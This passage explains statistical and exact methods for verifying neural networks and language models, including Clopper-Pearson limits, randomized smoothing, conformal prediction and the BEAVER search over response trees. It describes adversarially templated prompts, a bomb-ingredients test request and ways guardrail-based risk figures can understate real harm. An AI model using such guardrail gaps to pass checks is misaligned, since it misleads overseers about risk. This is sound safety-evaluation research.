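With no failures, lowering the limit tenfold takes ten times as many trials, whereas Hoeffding's formula requires a hundred times as many. This saving depends on having few or no failures. One failure in 3,000 trials raises the 95% limit from 0.10% to 0.16%, and three failures raise it to 0.26%.

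The stated confidence is a minimum. In a test of 3,000 trials, the lowest limit the method can return is 0.0998%, so the limit is always correct for a network with a true failure rate of 0.05%. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows that Clopper-Pearson intervals are conservative in this sense and proposes a randomized version whose actual confidence matches the stated confidence.

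### One failure proves more than a million successes

Some conclusions from a random test need no confidence level. If the network fails on an input, failure is possible, however the engineer came across that input. When there are finitely many possible inputs, the failure rate must also be above zero, because the test can only draw inputs with nonzero probability. When inputs are continuous, a single point has probability zero, but most networks are continuous functions. If such a network returns −5 where it should return at least 0, it also returns negative numbers for nearby inputs, and these all count towards the failure rate.

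Unless a test covers every possible input, passing every trial doesn't prove that a network can't fail. A network that fails on one input in a billion will pass a test of a million random trials 99.9% of the time, and a network with a low enough failure rate would pass a longer test just as often.

The asymmetry applies to claims that something never happens. A single failure refutes the claim that a network never fails, but not the claim that it fails less than once in a thousand times. Random samples give only statistical evidence for or against a claim about a nonzero rate.

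### What 95% confidence leaves open

When a procedure has 95% confidence, a particular limit it returns is not necessarily 95% likely to be true, and after a test that finds no failures, the probability can be far from 95%.

Suppose a laboratory tests 10,000 networks with 3,000 trials each. A hundred of them are good and fail on 0.01% of inputs. The other 9,900 are bad and fail on 0.2%. About 74 of the good networks will pass every trial, since $0.9999^{3000} \approx 0.74$. Each bad network has only a 0.25% chance of doing so, but about 24 of the 9,900 will. The procedure gives all 98 or so of these networks the same upper limit on the failure rate, 0.1%, which is false for about a quarter of them.

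The procedure still meets its guarantee. It returns a false limit for about 170 of the 10,000 networks, or 1.7%, well below the permitted 5%. But the errors are concentrated among the networks with the best results, the ones people will want to use.

The probability that a particular network's failure rate is below 0.1%, given its test results, is a Bayesian posterior. To calculate it, we need a prior, the probability of each possible failure rate before the test. We multiply each prior probability by the probability of the observed result at that failure rate, then rescale the products to sum to 1. In the laboratory, the proportions of good and bad networks are the prior, and the posterior after a clean test is 75%.

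Usually nobody knows such proportions. With a uniform prior, under which every failure rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, 3,000 clean trials give a posterior probability of 95.03% that the rate is below 0.1%. That is almost exactly the confidence level, which may be why people confuse posterior probability with confidence. But a uniform prior assumes that, before any trials, a failure rate between 50% and 51% is as likely as one below 1%, and few people believe that about a network they have just trained.

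A prior can even make the claim that failure is impossible look well supported. Suppose we give probability one half to "this network never fails" and spread the other half uniformly over all failure rates. After 3,000 clean trials, the posterior probability that it never fails is 3001/3002, or 99.97%. This is so high mostly because the prior gave very little probability to failure rates that are low but not zero. A posterior is usually what people want, since it is the probability that a claim about the network is true given the test results, but it is only as good as the prior. A confidence level needs no prior, but it is not the probability that the claim is true.

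### What the test must get right

The calculations above assume that the samples are independent and come from the distribution named in the claim. Suppose a test set has 3,000 questions, made by rewording 100 questions 30 times each. If all the versions of a question succeed or fail together, there are only 100 independent trials, and a test with no failures supports an upper limit of 3.0% on the failure rate instead of 0.1%. Sampling from the wrong distribution is a separate problem that more samples cannot fix.

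The engineer must also choose the property before seeing the outputs. Suppose someone reads 3,000 outputs and notices that none contains the word "harbor". The zero-failure formula doesn't give 95% confidence that the word appears in less than 0.1% of outputs. Of a thousand words that each appear in exactly 0.1% of outputs, about 50 will be missing from the sample by chance, and "harbor" may be one of them. Testing the new property requires a new sample.

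Deciding when to stop based on the results can weaken the guarantee in the same way. Suppose an engineer wants to show at 95% confidence that a network's failure rate is below 0.2%, which takes 1,497 trials without a failure. If a failure occurs, the engineer extends the test to about 2,370 trials, where one failure is allowed, and if a second occurs, to about 3,150, where two are allowed. Each of these tests is valid on its own, but a network with a failure rate of exactly 0.2% has about a 9% chance of passing at least one of them. If the engineer keeps extending the test indefinitely, the network will eventually pass with probability 1.

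One solution is to fix the number of trials in advance, which *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems* describes as the usual practice in the field. It also studies an alternative, the confidence sequence, a running series of limits that are all correct at once with the stated confidence. This lets the engineer look at the results after every trial and stop at any point. A crude version allows an error probability of 2.5% at the first look and halves it at each later look, so the total never exceeds 5%.

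The probability that at least one of several limits is false is at most the sum of their separate error probabilities. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) uses this to give each of $3M$ limits an error probability of $\beta/(3M)$, so that all of them hold together with confidence $1-\beta$.

Without such a correction, a report on 100 properties at 95% confidence each could contain five false limits on average. To have 95% confidence that all 100 limits are true, the correction requires 99.95% confidence in each. Showing that a failure rate is below 0.1% then takes 7,598 trials without a failure, instead of 2,995. The same trials can serve for all 100 properties, because the probability that at least one limit is false is no more than the sum of the individual error probabilities, even when the errors are related.

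An engineer who uses the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, as Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues do, needs no correction for claims that differ only in the threshold for a single number. The inequality limits the largest gap between the cumulative distribution function of the samples and the true one, and it requires the same number of samples as Hoeffding's inequality. With 38,005 samples, we can be 99.9% confident that the estimated probabilities of an output below 1, below 2 and below every other value are all within 0.01 of the truth.

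Finally, the test needs a way to decide whether each output is a failure. A short program can reliably check whether a number is negative, but if the judge is a person or another model, a test that finds no failures limits only the rate of failures the judge notices. If we know the judge catches at least half of all failures, a limit of 0.1% on the rate of noticed failures implies a limit of 0.2% on the actual rate. Without any information about how many failures the judge misses, we can't limit the actual rate. False alarms are less harmful because the upper limit remains correct, though higher than necessary.

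### Sampling inside a network verifier

The zero-failure formula also gives a lower bound on future values, as the statistician Samuel Wilks worked out in 1942. With confidence $1-R^n$, at least a fraction $R$ of future values will be no smaller than the smallest of $n$ sampled values. This is because more than a fraction $1-R$ of the distribution can lie below that smallest value only if all $n$ samples missed the lowest $1-R$ of the distribution, which has probability at most $R^n$. The bound requires no knowledge of the network, and several verifiers are built on it.

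ε-ProVe, the program by Marzari and colleagues that gave the 3.61% limit for the aircraft network N4,3, draws random inputs from a region and records the network's outputs. If all the outputs are safe, or all are unsafe, it lists the region accordingly. Otherwise it halves the region and tests again, as in branch and bound, down to a minimum size.

Every listed region is a separate claim, so being confident in all of them at once requires more samples in each. Being 99.9% confident that one region is at least 99.5% safe takes 1,379 samples. Being equally confident that all of 10,000 regions are that safe takes about 3,250 samples in each. Marzari and colleagues used 3,500.

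On one aircraft network, ε-ProVe took 27 seconds to list 2,462 regions as safe, which together cover 97.47% of the inputs being checked. A sample of a million random inputs gave an estimated safe share of 99.25%. On another network, ε-ProVe listed the entire input region as safe after a single round of sampling. That result supports only the claim that at least 99.5% of the region is safe, but a conventional verifier then proved that the network had no failures there.

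ε-ProVe is a wasteful way to measure a failure rate, because it can't count the safe inputs in pieces that remain mixed. For N4,3, whose exact rate is 1.43%, 100,000 plain random samples and the Clopper-Pearson method would typically give an upper limit of about 1.55% at 99.9% confidence. On networks of this kind, a million samples take less than a second. The advantage of ε-ProVe is that it shows where the safe inputs are, which an engineer needs to know in order to retrain the network or keep it away from the rest.

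SAVER can either estimate a probability or run a test that passes only if no sample fails. In one example, a network had to recognize a noisy handwritten 7 at least 99% of the time. Estimating the probability to within 0.01 took 38,005 samples, while the no-failure test, which is based on scenario optimization, took 1,251. (688 would have been enough by the zero-failure formula.) The network failed both tests. Failing the second is only weak evidence that the network misses the 99% requirement, since a single error is enough to fail, and one error in 1,251 samples is compatible with a network that is right 99.9% of the time.

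When the test fails, SAVER can enlarge the set of acceptable outputs until it passes, or shrink a set that is needlessly large. For a small network whose inputs often took extreme values, it searched for a disc containing 99.9% of the outputs. With 12,510 samples, it chose a disc that contained every sampled output and had a radius of about 16,200. With 3.8 million samples, it could leave out the most extreme 0.1%, and the radius shrank to about 770. Strictly, the guarantee for the smaller disc is 99.8%, because the disc contains 99.9% of the samples and the margin of error is 0.1 percentage points.

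*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* adds sampling to the CROWN method, which needs a range for every unit's value before it can bound the network's output. Ranges that are certain to be correct are often much too wide, so the paper's program, PT-LiRPA, estimates the ranges from up to 350,000 random inputs. But a sampled range always lies inside the true one, so bounds built on it may be wrong for some inputs. Wilks's result limits the share of such inputs.

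To cover all inputs, PT-LiRPA widens each range by an amount calculated from the gaps between the most extreme samples. The calculation uses extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima and minima, and assumes that the extreme values follow a curve of a certain shape. The formula is exact only in the limit of infinitely many samples. The confidence level therefore depends on an assumption that Hoeffding's inequality and the Clopper-Pearson method don't need. In the paper's toy example, the widened range for the output ended at 18.83, below the true maximum of 18.89. When PT-LiRPA used this method only for the inner units and CROWN for the output, the final bounds contained the true range.

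On 96 image-classification questions from two sets used in a verification competition, a leading conventional verifier left eight undecided. With PT-LiRPA it settled all 96, and the total time fell from 2,983 seconds to 834. But the 92 answers of "safe" now each had 99% confidence instead of certainty, so one false answer among them would be unsurprising. Even 99% seems too high when the program has to divide a region, because it draws new samples for each part but doesn't divide the permitted error among the parts. A sensible compromise would be to run the conventional verifier first and use sampling only for the questions it leaves undecided.

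### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) changes the classifier to make it easier to certify, whereas the methods so far test a network as it is. The smoothed classifier adds normally distributed noise to many copies of the input, runs the network on each, and returns the most common answer. The aim is to guarantee that no small change to the input, even one chosen by an adversary, alters this answer.

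Let $p$ be the probability that the network gives the leading answer when the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$. If someone moves the input by a distance of at most $r$, this probability can't fall below

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The reason is that noise around one point overlaps heavily with noise around a nearby point, so the network sees almost the same mixture of images in both cases. As long as the result is above one half, the leading answer stays in the lead. This holds for every $r$ below $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, whatever the network looks like inside.

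The formula is certain, but nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a large network. The certificate therefore uses a Clopper-Pearson lower limit on $p$ and has the same confidence level as that limit. Sampling is ideal here in one respect, because the operator generates the noise and so knows that the samples are independent and come from the right distribution.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski give current figures for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026). With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $r = 0.14$, an image can be certified only if the lower limit on $p$ is at least about 61%. They ran the network 2,000 times per image, using 50 runs to pick the leading answer and the other 1,950 to certify it, because the choice of answer must not depend on the samples that certify it. The method certified 70% of the images, and for 56% the certified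 answer was also correct.

Larger distances soon require too many runs to be practical. If all 1,950 runs agree, the lower limit on $p$ at 99.9% confidence is 99.65%, which certifies a distance of 1.35. Doubling that distance would take about 190 million runs, all in agreement, because the lower limit would have to be within about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ of 1.

Certificates without a confidence level are now possible for large classifiers too, if the designers plan for them. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) presents image classifiers with one to two billion parameters in which a change to the input can never grow as it passes through the layers. If the leading answer is far enough ahead, no small change can overturn it, and a single run of the network can establish this. The method doesn't apply to an ordinary network that is already trained, whereas randomized smoothing can use any classifier,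 including one that the operator can reach only over the internet. But the smoothing certificate covers only the majority vote, not the original network's answer to a single image.

### Guarantees that hold on average

Zargarbashi and colleagues reduce the computation that smoothing needs by giving up the guarantee for each individual image. Their test certifies an image after one run, plus the 50 used to choose the answer. They tune the test so that, on average, at most 5% of all future images are approved even though an adversary has changed the answer. Since the test approved only 56% of images, up to 9% of the approved ones could be wrongly approved without breaking the guarantee.

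This approach comes from conformal prediction, a method that gives each prediction a set of answers that usually contains the true one. Suppose we have 999 examples that have known answers and weren't used in training. For each example, we calculate a score that is high when the network assigns the true answer a low probability, and we find the 950th lowest score. For a new input, the prediction set contains every answer whose score is no higher than that.

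If the new example comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000. The probability that it ranks 950th or lower is 95% (ties can only raise this probability), so the set contains the true answer with at least that probability. The proof makes no assumption about the network or the distribution. It requires only that the examples be exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally probable. This is a weaker condition than independence.

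Conformal prediction's 95% is an average over both the new input and the choice of the 999 examples. With one particular choice of examples, the long-run share of prediction sets that contain the correct answer may be 94% or 96%. Across choices, this share has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points with 999 examples and about 2.2 with only 99. Clopper-Pearson limits give the failure rate and the confidence as separate figures, whereas basic conformal prediction combines them into one.

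The average also hides differences between inputs. If 90% of inputs are easy and their sets always contain the true answer, the sets for the other 10% can miss it half the time and the overall figure will still be 95%. A patient with an unusual condition may be in that 10%. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, point out that people often want a guarantee for the individual case, but that an exact one is impossible without assumptions about the distribution.

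With continuous inputs, the examples almost certainly don't include the exact input in question. Other inputs are evidence about it only if we assume that similar inputs have similar answers. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) recounts that without this assumption, a method that must be right 95% of the time for every input has to return useless sets, such as the set of all possible answers.

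An engineer can guarantee coverage for separate groups if they define the groups beforehand and have examples from each. For instance, calibrating separately on photographs taken at night gives 95% coverage for night photographs as a group. Dividing the groups further leaves fewer examples in each, and with fewer than 19 examples, the only set that guarantees 95% coverage is the one containing every possible answer.

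## Can certainty reach the answers of a language model?

Exact verification takes a lot of computation even for small networks, but the probability of a given response can be calculated for a language model with billions of weights. For a fixed prompt, the model computes the token probabilities, so an engineer doesn't have to assume a distribution. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and calculating it requires running the network but not analyzing its weights.

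In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) gave an early 13-billion-parameter model from Meta a passage of *The Great Gatsby*. They calculated that it would continue with the novel's exact words 14.31% of the time if each token were sampled from the 40 most probable. The calculation took a single run of the network because they already knew which text to look for.

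Most properties cover too many responses to calculate the probability of each one. For example, with a 50-token text and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion texts differ from the original in at most two places. Cooper and colleagues still added up the probabilities of three continuations that were exact or near copies. The total was 35.79%, so the probability that the model produces an exact or near copy is certainly at least that high.

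### Searching the tree of responses

All possible responses form a tree, in which each branch adds a token. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, apply branch and bound to this tree. Their program, also called BEAVER, keeps a list of unresolved items, which are partial responses and complete responses it hasn't checked yet. At the start the list contains only the empty response, with probability 1. The program then repeatedly takes the most probable item:

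- If the item is a partial response, the program runs the network once to get the probability of every next token, including the token that ends the response. The resulting continuations replace the item on the list.
- If the item is a complete response, a fixed procedure checks whether it has the property. The program adds its probability to the satisfying total or the violating total.

Suppose someone asks a model where a certain person lives, and the property is that the response doesn't name the town, which is Leeds.

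| Step | Action | Satisfying | Violating | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the network on the prompt: "Sorry" 0.65, "Leeds" 0.30, all other tokens 0.05 together | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Run it on "Sorry": the response ends (0.60) or continues (0.05) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Check the response "Sorry" | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 4 | Run it on "Leeds": the response always ends here (0.30) | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 |
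| 5 | Check the response "Leeds" | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The probability that the response keeps the town private is at least 0.6, and at most 0.7 because the unresolved 0.1 might all satisfy the property. These limits are certain after every step, because the probability of a partial response equals the total probability of all the complete responses that begin with it. The only condition is that generation eventually ends, which a maximum length ensures.

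If later text can't undo a violation, the program can check partial responses too. In the example, it would immediately classify "Leeds" and every possible continuation, saving a run of the network.

Current models have vocabularies of about 150,000 tokens, so BEAVER keeps at most the 500 most probable tokens at each step. It adds the probability of the others to the upper limit, as if they all led to satisfying responses, so the limits stay sound. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) describes an earlier program that also narrowed the search to the most probable tokens, but it verified text generation restricted to those tokens.

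BEAVER stops when no unresolved partial response has a probability above a chosen tolerance, such as 0.001. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other search that expands one partial response per run can reach this point in fewer runs. A partial response is never more probable than its own beginning, so taking the most probable one first expands exactly those above the tolerance, and every other search must expand them too. The probabilities of all partial responses of a given length add up to at most 1, so fewer than 1,000 of them can exceed 0.001. For responses of up to 32 tokens, the search therefore needs fewer than 32,000 runs, although the number of possible texts has more than 160 digits.

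The tolerance applies to each unresolved item, not to their total. In an example from Wadhwa and colleagues, a tolerance of 0.08 leaves limits of 0.58 and 0.91 because many small unresolved items add up to 0.33.

### Three tasks and five models

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with public weights and 4 to 70 billion parameters. In the privacy task, the model completes a list of names and email addresses, and a response violates the property if it contains one of 3,294 addresses from the leaked emails of the energy company Enron. In the secure-code task, the model continues a C or C++ program that breaks off just before an insecure line, and pattern-matching rules check for insecure code. In the toxicity task, the model finishes a sentence and the classifier Detoxify scores the text. Responses had at most 16 tokens in the privacy task and 32 in the other two.

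Each task had 300 prompts, all with instructions meant to make the model misbehave. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if the probability that a response satisfies the property is below 90%, and safe otherwise. An upper limit on this probability below 90% proves that the prompt is risky, and a lower limit of at least 90% proves that it is safe. If 90% lies between the limits, the prompt stays undecided.

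| Model | Toxicity: risky / safe / undecided | Secure code: risky / safe / undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 / 142 / 104 | 103 / 54 / 143 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 / 1 / 18 | 117 / 59 / 124 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 / 0 / 38 | 120 / 19 / 161 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93 / 74 / 133 | 97 / 57 / 146 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 / 1 / 20 | 155 / 25 / 120 |

The BEAVER paper compares its verifier with a sampling verifier that is also sound. The sampling verifier draws complete responses at random and adds the calculated probability of each new one to the satisfying or violating total. Which responses it finds depends on chance, but its limits are always correct. The method is slow because every draw takes one model run per token, and a repeated response adds nothing to either total.

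With the same maximum number of runs, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many toxicity prompts risky as the sampling verifier did, and used less than a quarter as many runs. On secure code, it proved only 1.2 times as many risky (592 against 485 over the five models), with about two thirds as many runs. In the privacy task, a few addresses held most of the probability, and both methods reached almost the same verdicts. There, BEAVER needed 15 to 26 runs per prompt, about a thirteenth as many as the sampling verifier.

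The factor of 7.6 compares two methods that both give certainty, and ordinary statistics would do much better than the sampling verifier. The toxicity and secure-code tasks allowed 2,500 runs per prompt, enough to draw 78 responses of 32 tokens. With a risk threshold of 10%, the Clopper-Pearson method would show at 99.9% confidence that a prompt is risky if 18 of those responses were violations, and that it is safe if none were. A prompt that leads to violations half the time would almost always produce at least 18. Ordinary sampling would probably settle most prompts at a threshold this coarse. But if all 1,500 verdicts on a task had 99.9% confidence, one or two could easily be false, whereas BEAVER's verdicts have no such error rate.

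Between 120 and 161 of the 300 secure-code prompts stayed undecided for each model. Most of them had not run out of budget. BEAVER had expanded every partial response above the tolerance of 0.001, and too much probability remained in the less probable ones. Wadhwa and colleagues tried other tolerances on the secure-code prompts with Qwen3-4B:

| Tolerance | Undecided prompts | Average gap between limits | Runs per prompt |
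|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 176 | 0.39 | about 220 |
| 0.001 | 143 | 0.25 | about 1,160 |
| 0.0001 | 99 | 0.15 | about 6,130 |

Every tenfold reduction multiplied the cost by more than five, and a third of the prompts were still undecided at the end.

Safe behavior can be especially hard to prove, because a model can phrase a refusal in many ways. Wadhwa and colleagues also tested a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They sampled this reasoning 50 times for each of ten toxicity prompts, and 301 of the 500 samples ended in a decision to refuse. For each of those 301, BEAVER then bounded the probabilities of the answers that could follow. It proved the answer safe in one case and risky in nine, and left 291 undecided.

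### Response length and sampling settings

Response length limits BEAVER much more than model size does. In the toxicity task, BEAVER had to run the 70-billion-parameter model an average of 511 times per prompt and the 4-billion-parameter model 560 times, although each run of the larger model takes more computation. BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt on average in the toxicity and secure-code tasks.

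Suppose the most probable next token always has a probability of 0.95. The most probable 32-token response has a probability of about 0.19, and after 135 tokens even the most probable beginning has a probability below 0.001. If the model's answers are longer than that, a search with this tolerance stops before it completes any of them. Unless the search finds violations in partial responses, the limits stay at 0 and 1.

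Cutting responses short makes the search feasible but weakens the claim. BEAVER treats a response as complete once it reaches 32 tokens, so the result doesn't cover violations after that point.

The main results also assume a temperature of 1. Temperature rescales the token probabilities before sampling. A value of 1 leaves them unchanged, and lower values favor the most probable tokens. A service with a different setting has a different output distribution and needs its own verification, which may be easier. Wadhwa and colleagues repeated the secure-code test on Qwen3-4B at temperature 0.7, sampling from at most 20 candidate tokens at each step. Undecided prompts fell from 144 to 9, and safe prompts rose from 53 to 189. When the model always chose the most probable token, no prompts were undecided, and risky prompts fell from 103 to 85.

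BEAVER needs next-token probabilities, which developers have for their own models and anyone can compute for a model with public weights. Even with full access, the software running the model may return slightly different probabilities each time. Because of this, two runs of BEAVER with the same settings gave different verdicts on 3 to 6 of 300 prompts. Each verdict is certain only for the probabilities that BEAVER received.

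### Certain limits on one side only

A search that looks only for violations can still prove a lower limit on their probability. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the network's internal activity to guide such a search. The method averages the activity separately for 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to a prompt, then subtracts one average from the other. The search prioritizes partial responses that are probable and whose activity resembles the harmful group's. Whenever it finds a harmful response, it adds that response's probability to the lower limit. If the activity is a poor guide, the search finds fewer harmful responses, but the limit is still correct.

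In one test, Llama 3.2 3B was asked for the ingredients of a bomb, and the search was limited to 1,000 generated tokens. The search proved that the probability of a harmful response at temperature 1 was at least 4 in 10 million. Ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens found no harmful response, which gave a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval of 0 to 5.2%. The true probability could lie almost anywhere between 4 in 10 million and 5.2%.

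At temperature 1, the network gives every token a positive probability, so every text is possible unless the software excludes some tokens. A lower limit on the probability is therefore informative only if it is large enough to matter. For another model and a similar prompt, the highest such limit that Nazeri and colleagues proved was about 3 in 100 trillion.

One-sided limits can be tight when a few responses hold most of the probability. For another passage of *The Great Gatsby* and a different model, Cooper and colleagues proved a lower limit of about 1% on the probability of a near copy, meaning one with at most five token edits. That limit was 89% of the estimate from 10,000 samples, and the search took about as much computation as generating 20 samples.

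A method that sets no upper limit on the probability of violations cannot prove a prompt safe. Wadhwa and colleagues wrote their own version of Nazeri and colleagues' method and ran it on 50 prompts per task with the same budget as BEAVER. For Gemma-3-12B, it proved 20 toxicity prompts risky, compared with 47 for BEAVER, and 13 secure-code prompts, compared with 18. A prompt counted as risky if violations had a probability above 10%. That threshold suits BEAVER, whereas Nazeri and colleagues designed their search for far rarer violations.

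### From one prompt to many

People send a released model many different prompts, and a result that is certain for one prompt may not hold for another. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore use statistics to estimate how often BEAVER would prove a prompt risky. For the secure-code task, they pair each of 32 unfinished programs with 128 sets of adversarial instructions and draw 300 prompts independently from the 4,096 combinations, all equally likely. They count the prompts that BEAVER proves risky and calculate a Clopper-Pearson interval from the count. For Gemma-3-12B, the count is 117 and the 95% interval runs from 33.4% to 44.8%.

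The true share of risky prompts may be higher than 44.8%, because that figure is calculated by counting undecided prompts as not risky. Counting all 124 of them as risky gives a valid upper limit of about 85%. Drawing more prompts would narrow the range between 33% and 85% only a little, because most of its width comes from the undecided prompts.

The combined claim has 95% confidence, even though each of the 300 individual results is certain. If the draw contains unusually many risky prompts, the lower limit on their share can be false while all 300 results are true. Better verification of each prompt can't prevent this. Certainty about the individual results is still useful because it leaves the random draw as the only source of error. If each result had 99.9% confidence instead, the probability that at least one was false could be as high as 30%. An engineer could fix that with fairly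 little extra work by raising the confidence of each result.

Running BEAVER on all 4,096 secure-code prompts would also remove the statistical layer, giving a range that is certain to contain the share of risky prompts. In the experiments, BEAVER processed 32 prompts at a time and finished one every 4.7 seconds on average, so the full set would take a little over five hours for one model.

Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, came close to this with a small model that plans how to manufacture a part. Each part is described by six features, which have only 7,840 possible combinations. Their program follows the probable branches of the response tree and counts the rest as unknown. For the version of the model trained on the most data, it proved that for each of the 1,176 parts in the test set, the model has at least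 a 90% probability of producing a complete plan with its steps in a permitted order. This claim about the test set needs no confidence level. Checking the other 6,664 parts would only take more computing time, though the result might differ.

Nobody can list all the prompts that a public chatbot will receive. *Lumos* (2025) presents a programming language for describing large prompt distributions and drawing independent prompts from them. This satisfies the independence assumption, but it doesn't make the distribution realistic. Wadhwa and colleagues' prompts come from templates designed to provoke bad behavior, so the 33% for Gemma-3-12B doesn't estimate the share of ordinary prompts that are risky.

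Adversaries don't draw their prompts from any stated distribution. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability that a model with a narrow job, such as customer support, gives an off-topic response, even when an adversary writes the prompt.

### What the checker counts

All of these guarantees depend on a procedure that decides whether a response has the property. Nazeri and colleagues used simple word lists in several tests. In one test, the prompt was a request for software to break into a neighbor's Wi-Fi, and any response that included the name of one of three programs counted as harmful. One of the responses they list includes a warning that hacking is illegal, followed by the name of Scapy, a general-purpose networking tool. The probability of such responses counts toward the guaranteed lower limit on harm, whether or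 not a person would call them harmful.

With a learned classifier, the result also depends on the threshold the engineer sets. In an earlier BEAVER experiment with 318 toxicity prompts, raising Detoxify's threshold from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number of risky prompts for Llama-3.1-8B from 243 to 201. Both counts are correct for their own definition of toxicity. Spieker and colleagues found a larger difference with a model that writes chemical formulas as text. For the 90 prompts where their program found at least one valid molecule, they proved that the model produces a complete formula with a probability of at least 24.8% on average. When they also required the formula to describe a chemically possible molecule, the proved minimum was 8.4%.

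A guarantee can look especially strong when the same model both filters the responses and defines the risk. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) uses a guardrail model to score text as a language model writes it, and rewrites passages that score badly. It derives an upper limit on the remaining risk at a stated confidence, but defines that risk by the guardrail's own score. Suppose that 10% of a model's responses are harmful, that the guardrail recognizes 80% of these and raises no false alarms, and that the system redraws every response the guardrail rejects. Of every 100 responses, 92 pass, including 2 harmful ones, so the actual rate of harmful responses is 2.2%, while the risk according to the guardrail is zero.

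Measuring the checker's errors can close this gap. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses Clopper-Pearson limits to bound the share of attacks that a language-model guardrail misses. It compares many candidate instructions and divides the permitted error among them, so the limits stay valid for whichever candidate the engineer picks.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, correct for both missed failures and false alarms. Let $a$ be the share of real failures that a judge flags, $b$ the share of good responses it flags by mistake, and $p$ the true failure rate. The judge then flags a share

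$$q = b + (a-b)\,p$$

of all responses. If $a$ is 90% and $b$ is 5%, a true failure rate of 10% makes the judge flag 13.5% of responses. A model whose true rate is below 10% gets fewer flags than that.

In practice, an engineer has to estimate $a$ and $b$ by labeling some responses, and the test must allow for errors in these estimates. Suppose the engineer labels 500 responses, finds 50 failures, and measures the rates above. The judge then labels 10,000 more responses. For the engineer to have 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 10%, the judge may flag at most 11.7% of these, according to Feng and colleagues' formula, which uses a normal approximation. If the engineer knew $a$ and $b$ exactly, the limit would be 12.9%.

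The same kind of correction could turn BEAVER's limits on what Detoxify flags into limits on what people consider toxic, but the new limits would have a confidence level because they would depend on a sample of human labels. Those labels would have to come from responses to the prompt in question, since a classifier may make more mistakes on some prompts than on others. The privacy task doesn't need human labels because a program can reliably find a listed email address in a response, unless the model spells out the "at" and the "dot".

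## What can be said about outputs too rare to sample?

The lower limit on how often Llama 3.2 3B gives a harmful response to the bomb request is 4 in 10 million, and the upper limit is 5.2%. These are about five percentage points apart, but the upper limit is 130,000 times the lower. Over a million such requests, the model might produce anywhere from no harmful responses to about 52,000.

The absolute error of an estimate is its distance from the true value, and the relative error is that distance divided by the true value. A modest number of samples can keep the absolute error small. For example, 38,005 samples are enough to estimate a rate to within 0.01 at 99.9% confidence. But if the true rate is one in a billion, the estimate from that many samples will almost certainly be 0, which has an absolute error of one billionth but a relative error of 100%.

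The relative error of an estimated failure rate depends on how many failures the test finds. After $k$ failures, the standard error is about $1/\sqrt{k}$ of the estimate, so reducing it to 10% of the estimate takes about 100 failures. If the network fails once in a billion runs, that means running it about 100 billion times.

### Telling a tiny probability from zero

Suppose a program could take any network and return an estimate between half and twice the true failure probability. The estimate would have to be exactly 0 if the network never fails and above 0 otherwise. The program would therefore show whether a network can fail, however rarely.

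When a network encodes a 3-SAT formula, this amounts to asking whether the formula has a solution. If the program were fast, it would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP.

Excluding networks that never fail doesn't make the task easier. An engineer can add one deliberate failure to a formula's network and give it four extra yes-or-no inputs, arranged so that each solution of the formula produces eight failing inputs. Then exactly one input fails if the formula has no solution, and at least nine fail if it has any. An estimate within a factor of two is therefore enough to tell whether the formula has a solution.

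The argument applies only to a program that works on every network, including those built from formulas, and whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the network, even when failures are extremely rare. A network trained for an ordinary job may be much easier to check. The argument doesn't rule out plain sampling, because its running time grows as failures get rarer. The conclusion that no such program exists also depends on P ≠ NP, the unproved conjecture that no polynomial-time method solves NP-complete problems. If the program may make random choices and occasionally err, the conjecture has to cover random methods too.

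Larry Stockmeyer proved a partial converse in 1983: a randomized algorithm with instant answers to NP questions could estimate the number of solutions to within any fixed factor. Estimating a probability to within a factor of two is therefore about as hard as an NP-complete problem, while computing it exactly is #P-complete and probably harder.

AI systems settled several questions in complexity theory in 2026, but P versus NP was still open in late November, according to Ya Libnan's *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026). Even a proof that P = NP might not provide a method fast enough to use. That month, AI models proved a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, which concerns the permanent, a relative of the determinant in which every term has a plus sign. According to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, the proof shows that additions and multiplications alone can't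 compute the permanent in a polynomial number of steps.

That result is about exact calculation, which can be much harder than estimation. In 2004, Jerrum, Sinclair and Vigoda published a fast randomized algorithm that estimates the permanent of any matrix without negative entries to within any chosen relative error.

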